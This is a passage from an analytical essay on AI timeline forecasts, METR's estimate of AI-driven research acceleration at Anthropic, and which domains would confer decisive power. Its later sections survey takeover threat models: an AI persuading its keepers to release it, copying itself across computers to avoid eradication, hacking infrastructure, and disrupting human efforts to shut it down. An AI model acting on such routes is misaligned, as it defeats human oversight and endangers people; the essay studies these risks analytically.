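| 1.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 years | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |

In the faster scenario, the disagreement about the requirement matters much less because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Lifland considers some such acceleration likely. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the trend must curve upward before then. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but we can't infer from it when that will happen.

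The forecast date of the Automated Coder milestone can depend almost entirely on whether successive doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the single parameter controlling this in the AI Futures Model could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

METR's time-horizon measurements also have problems. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that the people who set the human baseline times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for shorter tasks. Because of how METR fits its curve, a model that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon.

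By August 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had acknowledged a huge weakness in their earlier method. They don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Measuring how much AI speeds up engineers

Their preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect and 2 means that engineers work twice as fast. Their simplest model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the time until the milestone is

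$$t = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

where $u_0$ is the present uplift, $d$ is the doubling time and $u^*$ is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were 2, five months and 20. The formula then gives 5 × log₂(19), about 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

Uncertainty about the threshold affects the forecast less here than it did with time horizons. The group's full model uses a threshold of 32 instead of 20, which delays the milestone by only three and a half months. Uncertainty about the present uplift matters far more. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4, which would bring the milestone forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and the lower figure would delay the milestone until spring 2030.

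Neither of those figures is reliable. An earlier METR experiment found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them, so the Anthropic survey is probably too high. METR thinks its own result is too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wants to give up AI.

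The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. In Anthropic's surveys, the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure is the median for a group chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Part of the increase could come from the change in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers. Kokotajlo's more cautious figure of five months is based partly on other researchers' opinions.

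Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding project, to avoid relying on surveys. AI judges estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

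Even a perfect measurement of uplift could lead to the wrong conclusion about a very uneven AI. Suppose an AI does 95% of an engineer's work instantly but can't do the rest, which might include working out what a vague request means. An engineer using it would finish in a twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20, which is Kokotajlo's threshold. But the AI would finish nothing without engineers, so the company would keep them and the AI would fail the preference test.

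The full AI Futures Model assumes such gaps won't last, because the forecasters think it unrealistic for people to always remain better at some important coding tasks. That is probably right in the long run, but in the meantime a very uneven AI could be enormously useful to engineers without being able to replace them.

### Anthropic's figures on code and research

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect and the most misleading of the four measures. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its stock market listing documents that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

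Taken literally, 45 is more than twice the uplift that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder. But compilers, which translate software into processor instructions, already write nearly all the code that computers run, and they have not replaced programmers. The speedup depends on how much of the job remains once the code is written. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work instead of writing code line by line. If writing code had taken up 40% of their time and now took none, they would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

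Infobae also notes that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be one line or a large set of changes, and doesn't specify how much of the code is used without human edits. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers will ask for a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves.

The figures are still evidence of a large effect. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered an earlier report that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output need not have risen as much, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. But if the code was as good and concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

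Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In August it believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both estimates could be right, since researchers who produce twice as much may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

For the researcher milestone, the more relevant figure is Anthropic's estimate, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI judges can be far too generous, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects. The rise from February to August is better evidence than the 26% figure, provided the ratings were equally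 generous in both months.

An AI that leads a quarter of the work is also far from being a SAR, which has to do all of it. The remaining three-quarters may include the decisions that most need research taste. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at those too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's August update, preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research suggest that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste. However, P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, which many research decisions don't have.

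Anthropic said in November that people still lead the development of its models, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). None of these figures shows that Claude had become an Automated Coder by the autumn of 2026, and the evidence that it had not become a SAR is stronger.

### How the coder forecasts changed

*AI 2027* placed the superhuman coder in March 2027. The scenario's creators considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, because the distribution had a long tail of later dates. These are the medians at each stage, including those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the first forecast:

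| Published | Milestone | Median dates |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo 2028, Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |

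The forecasts moved later during 2025, mostly because the forecasters found mistakes in their model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before the milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

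A coding error had made this worse. Halfway between an uplift of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the old model should have used 1.87, but it used 3.06. The error alone moved one version of the forecast by about nine months.

The other three years came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of how time horizons grow, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. The table understates the shift, because an Automated Coder is easier to build than a superhuman coder and should arrive sooner.

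By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again, this time because of new evidence. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reduction was a matter of judgment, and it shows how freely forecasters could change the requirement.

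In August the group added coding uplift to the model, along with a method that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Both gave dates similar to those from time horizons, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his settings for the full one.

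*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%. At that rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of this.

The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Even so, Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. In November, all three forecasters moved their expected dates much earlier, after METR estimated how much AI was already accelerating Anthropic's progress.

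## Judging whether superiority in AI research spreads to other domains

AI research differs from every other domain because its product is better AI. A chess program that gets better at chess gains no other abilities. But a company could use a system that excels only at AI research to build a successor with better vision, memory and planning, so the unevenness might not last long.

Superiority in AI research will spread to other domains only if AI speeds up that research a great deal and the research improves the skills the system lacks. There is now some evidence of a speedup at one company, but very little evidence about whether the research improves those skills.

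### How the feedback loop works

The AI Futures Project's model starts with coding. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, such as training a small model with a changed method, and each experiment needs code. If AI writes that code faster, the company can set up more experiments each week.

Experiments also need computing power, and a company has a limited number of chips. Once all the chips are in use, having code ready sooner only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. Further improvements in coding therefore matter less and less in the model.

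A company in this position can still make more discoveries by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. That requires research taste, which the AI Futures Project expects to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion.

The company then uses its discoveries to train a new model. If the new model is better at coding and has better taste, the next round of discoveries comes sooner. The model may also improve at things unrelated to AI research, because the company can apply a better training method to any skill for which it has data or a way to practice.

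### What faster coding can and can't do

If coding takes up a share $f$ of research time and becomes $s$ times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 are coding, and coding becomes 30 times as fast. The coding now takes 2 hours and everything else still takes 40, so the project takes 42 hours and research is about 2.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 40 hours would remain, so research could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

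Better taste avoids this limit because it reduces the number of experiments. Say the 100 hours consisted of ten experiments of 10 hours each, and that faster coding cuts each one to 4.2 hours. If the AI also chooses experiments well enough to make the same discovery with five, the project takes 21 hours, and research is 4.8 times as fast. With two, the project takes 8.4 hours, and research is about 12 times as fast. Taste has a limit too, since most ideas need at least one experiment, but that limit may be far away.

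The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which seems too strict. Kwa points out that if other work were an absolute bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only so far. In the 60% example, output could rise at most 2.5-fold, far less than Anthropic's eightfold increase. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

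But when code is easy to produce, researchers can also use it to replace some of their other work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who had seen promising directions emerge because people can give Claude ten ideas and "just see what sticks". Testing all ten takes less taste than picking the best one in advance, although it uses more computing power.

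### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides the best evidence on the size of the speedup. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

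Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

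METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could give other companies a road map for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also describes the worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR nevertheless said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

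The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the public scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain, and after allowing for that, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR's main reason lay elsewhere in its analysis, and that the scores were just the only part Anthropic didn't redact. This is a fair defense of METR, but it means everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment.

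Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's recent acceleration came partly from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training.

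### Why faster progress is a bigger claim than faster staff

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Their number matches a calculation in which the different causes multiply one another and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

All other causes then contribute a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15. Taking 80% of the additional speed instead would put AI's contribution at 1.8, so the method matters little here. The inputs matter more, since using Ord's 1.4 in place of 2 would lower AI's contribution to about 1.3.

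An overall speedup of 1.7 is much more impressive than staff working 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using METR's rounder figure of 2. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

AI improves through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Let $\sigma$ be the share of normal progress that comes from software, and $P$ the overall pace relative to normal. Software progress must then speed up by

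$$a = 1 + \frac{P-1}{\sigma}$$

For $P = 2$, this is 3 if software normally provides half of progress and 2.5 if it provides two-thirds. Cotra estimates it at 2.5 to 3.

Staff are also only one input to software progress, because they need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two inputs are about equally important and combine as

$$R = L^{1/2}\,C^{1/2}$$

where $R$ is the rate of software progress, $L$ is research labor and $C$ is computing power for experiments. If $C$ grows only as usual, labor has to increase by $a^2$. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra takes $a$ to be between 2 and 3, which requires staff to be four to nine times as productive.

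For the lower figure of 1.7, the same formulas give a software speedup of 2.1 to 2.4 and a staff speedup of roughly 4 to 6. Conversely, making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

Cotra thinks the true staff speedup may be about tenfold by now, because the easiest ideas are found first and each new improvement takes more work. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would be different, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

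In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their work about 12 times, twice the speedup they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This matches Cotra's estimate but supports it only weakly. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. People may also count work that adds little value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

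Cotra's result also depends on weighting the two inputs equally. If labor had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, a 2.5-fold software speedup would require staff to be about four times as productive, rather than just over six times. Staff may have sped up by less than any of these figures if Tadepalli is right about computing power, because with equal exponents, quadrupling the computing power for experiments would double software progress without any help from AI.

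### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

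They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate; steady exponential growth may be too slow an assumption |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration from automation |
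| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on when the speedup began and whether staff estimates are accurate |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration |
| The AI Futures Model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Keeps only simulations that the model had considered very unlikely |

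The last method used the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. The forecasters kept the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then, so the simulations they kept are extreme cases. If METR's result was so unexpected because the model's structure is flawed, those simulations may also be wrong about 2027.

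The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions. They warned that their quickly written update might contain mistakes. The predicted dates moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's report or Anthropic's data, and a mistake about Anthropic would affect nearly all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

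### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A SAR has to do everything that human researchers do, including work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI tested models on some of this work by giving them tasks its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round, in October 2026, scoring 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

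The second round, in November, tested six models, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

Hong found that the models' judgment was weak on research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be a serious problem in an automated research program, because a system that can't recognize better work may keep building on its own mistakes.

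These results are consistent with METR's, since AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. The results are more relevant to how soon AI could replace researchers. In the median simulation that the AI Futures Project kept, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what Hong saw.

But Epoch could test only public models, and Anthropic has stronger ones. Analyzing trends in AI is also different work from training a model. And the weaknesses may not last. If the tasks and grading were comparable, the best Claude score rose 17 points between the two rounds.

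### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Even a company with a SAR would not necessarily see an intelligence explosion. According to the AI Futures Project, a feedback loop driven by research taste alone speeds up only if the AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the balance. Hold computing power fixed, and suppose that each doubling of AI capability makes research $g$ times as productive, while the next doubling needs $h$ times as much research. Each doubling then takes $h/g$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next few go as follows:

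| | $g = 2$, $h = 1.6$ | $g = 2$, $h = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 4.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Third doubling | 3.8 months | 9.4 months |
| Time for five doublings | 20 months | 49 months |
| Long-run result | All doublings finish within 30 months | Progress keeps slowing |

In the left column, capability becomes infinite after 30 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They note that in finite systems, some friction normally lowers the growth rate long before infinity, making the curve S-shaped. AI could still pass far beyond human ability before the curve flattens. They consider the point at which friction would start to slow growth unknown.

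Diminishing returns could slow gains in ability. By one estimate, effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, ability would rise by only one step per year.

High-quality training data could also run out, although models may generate their own by practicing in simulations and the real world. Companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending on chips by about 2.5 times a year. More advanced models could need much more computing power to run, which would leave less for research. The current approach to AI may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

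METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments and data, and saw no evidence of any that would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

If an intelligence explosion fizzles, superintelligence might only be delayed. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the explosion dies out and superintelligence arrives only after computing power grows. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three, partly because he expected AI to help design and make chips, an effect the model leaves out. A company with vast amounts of AI labor might also switch to research that needs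 fewer experiments. Kokotajlo trusted the model's dates for the first milestones more than its estimates of how fast this later stage would go.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if the loop speeds up and produces an AI that is far better than people at AI research, judging the balance of power still requires knowing what else that AI can do. The AI Futures Project concedes that its model's translation from research skill to general skill, on which its TED-AI forecast depends, is "very rough". If a SAR arrives partway through 2027, an even chance of TED-AI before 2028 means an even chance that AI will catch up with top experts in nearly every other field within months.

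Tadepalli argues that METR's report should not change anyone's mind about whether superiority in AI research spreads to other fields, because it concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research may speed up, but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly get the data it needs to master other fields. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

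Software research is most likely to improve skills that an AI can practice on a computer and check quickly. Counting objects in pictures is probably one of them, since a SAR could generate millions of practice images and test different ways of processing them.

Other skills depend on feedback that a data center can't easily produce. A biologist learns which procedures fail by trying them in a laboratory, where cells take days to grow. A negotiator learns from how people react, and a manager may wait years to find out whether a reorganization worked. Faster software research would not make the cells grow faster. Companies may also keep the relevant records private.

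One good reply is that a SAR might invent methods that learn more from each example, so that it could master a field with the data people already have. Human experts show this is possible, since they learn their jobs from far less data than current models use. Kokotajlo considered data efficiency and continual learning from experience the two most plausible limitations of current methods. Both are problems in AI research, so a SAR might solve them.

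A SAR could also build better simulations. Claude's score on a simulated robotics test more than doubled between two recent versions, so AIs may be able to learn even physical skills partly in simulation. But an AI can learn from a simulation only what the designers know how to include, and designers understand the motion of a robot arm much better than they understand a cabinet meeting or an immune system.

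An AI with superhuman research ability would therefore probably overcome some weaknesses faster than others. It might close gaps in perception or memory within months, but gaps that take laboratory work or long experience with people to close could last for years, unless the AI learned to use much less data. This argument is based on how skills are acquired, and nobody has yet been able to test it on such an AI.

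For current systems, an evaluator can check whether the weak domains have also started to improve faster. Anthropic's index isn't enough to determine this, because it covers well-specified tasks. Flat scores also wouldn't prove that a domain had stalled. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores were not rising much faster than before, even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

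## Deciding which domains confer decisive power

AI research matters because it could give an AI abilities it doesn't have yet. But superhuman ability in some domains would confer decisive power on its own. An AI that became far better than people at hacking could be dangerous even if it never improved at anything else. Researchers have been listing such domains for more than a decade. Their lists overlap a good deal, even though the researchers were trying to answer different questions.

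### Six ways to choose the domains

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known list. He asked which tasks would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world, and said that an AI that sufficiently excels at one of them has a "superpower". There are six:

- *Intelligence amplification*: the AI can make itself smarter.
- *Strategizing*: it can achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition.
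- *Social manipulation*: it can recruit human supporters or persuade its keepers to release it.
- *Hacking*: it can steal money and computing power or take over infrastructure.
- *Technology research*: it can develop weapons and surveillance systems.
- *Economic productivity*: it can earn money to buy influence, services and hardware.

The six capabilities are not equally important. For example, an AI with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to this part of the book. In Bostrom's larger argument, which KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets out as a map, the list supports the premise that a superintelligence could bring any resource on earth under its control. Bostrom was mainly describing how an AI that already excelled at nearly everything might do that.

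Sotala took the opposite approach and asked about an AI that had only the abilities it needed for a takeover. He discussed three crucial capabilities that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He expected that there were others. Economic productivity isn't one of his three, presumably because it wouldn't by itself enable an AI to kill ten million people.

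In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wanted to identify AI systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously as a threat to humanity. An AI meets his "advanced capability" condition if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Several smaller systems can meet the condition together, but they have to automate the task almost fully.

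This condition suits uneven systems, because it doesn't require AGI or superintelligence. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger. The condition defines the important tasks by their result, so it doesn't identify which tasks actually grant power.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tied decisive power almost entirely to scientific ability. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he set the threshold at "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. He argued that having all the sciences at once is much more powerful than the sum of their separate effects. He expected such an AI to gain a decisive advantage and to overtake human scientists almost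 immediately, much as Go programs overtook the best players within about a year.

A reader of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a later version of the case, objected that "about as well as humans" could refer to one person or to all of humanity, and that even one person could be anywhere from average to exceptional. The idea that AI will gain ability in all the sciences together also fits awkwardly with events since 2023, because AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in laboratory work. Bensinger did allow that a STEM-level AGI might lack ability in a particular science, as many smart people do.

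Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives a much longer list, which includes general mental abilities as well as domains. Some of its thresholds are absolute, such as an AI knowing that it runs on a computer with an off switch, while others are relative to human ability, such as finding strategies no human would think of. It also describes "pivotal material capabilities", which include strong mastery of biology, factories that quickly copy themselves, and molecular nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision).

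Arbital's main example is an AI that can predict the shapes of proteins, design new proteins, and solve the remaining engineering problems in building nanotechnology. Such an AI would have potentially pivotal capabilities even if it did badly at everything else. AlphaFold has largely achieved the first step and other systems have made good progress on the second, but nobody has built the nanotechnology, so most of the difficulty is evidently in the last step.

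The newest list comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described how AI systems might soon overpower human institutions and discussed their potential advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

| Domain | Bostrom | Sotala | Carlsmith | MIRI | Arbital | Christiano |
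|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related science and technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Strategy | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| AI research | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Drones, robots and automated factories | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
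| Economic productivity | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

"Partly" means that the domain appears as an example, as part of a broader item, or elsewhere in the argument. For instance, Christiano treats AI research as the reason the other advantages could arrive soon.

Science, persuasion and hacking have the most support. The agreement on these domains is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Carlsmith acknowledges drawing on Bostrom's superpowers and Sotala was responding to Bostrom. The lists give evaluators a useful starting point but don't prove that no domain is missing.

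### Hacking

A superhuman hacker could steal money and secrets, and take control of other people's equipment. An AI acting for itself would also gain computing power, which would let it run faster or run more copies of itself. Carlsmith points out that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world could be very hard to eradicate.

AI was already competent at hacking in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organizations and breached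 a few of them.

The models of 2026 are stronger. OpenAI found its model Astra so good at hacking that it paused its biggest training project, though it later released Astra, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shaped Beijing's thinking on AI risk more than any other event in the past year or so. It sharpened an old worry about American cyber capabilities. A model that changes how a rival government thinks is already strategically relevant, although this account doesn't measure how well Mythos hacks.

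How much skill a hacker needs depends on the target. RSA, for example, is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number into two primes. The public record for factoring one of the official RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. People using AI coding agents then broke it twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

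With the best method known for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number $N$ is roughly proportional to

$$W(N) = \exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, an 896-bit key takes about 7 times as much work to break as an 829-bit one, and a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with data centers full of graphics chips. But a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum for new systems, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. An attacker who can break 1024-bit keys could therefore read the messages of an organization that still uses them, but not those of one that has switched to 2048-bit keys.

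The agents in September factored numbers by adapting existing software to graphics chips and running it on idle machines. They did not discover a faster factoring method, which shows that an AI can make an old defense obsolete through engineering, without a scientific breakthrough.

Most break-ins exploit faulty software or careless people rather than weak keys, and in those cases it is less clear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws, but a fix only helps once it is installed, which can take a hospital or power company months. Carlsmith expects future AI hackers to face defenses that are also improved by AI, so tests against today's systems can't show how much power superhuman hacking would confer.

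### Persuasion

An AI that is very good at persuasion can use other people's resources. It could recruit workers, promote a politician, or spread enough mistrust to keep institutions from responding to an emergency. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's concern that people might fail to agree on shutting down a dangerous AI, especially if the AI disrupted their attempts to coordinate.

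Controlled experiments show that AI can change people's minds. In a study published in 2024 by David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, and his colleagues, about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026, *Scaling Laws*).

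In the second, people talked with a chatbot that argued for a political candidate. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. These shifts are small, but the larger one was about four times the typical effect of the video advertisements tested in earlier elections.

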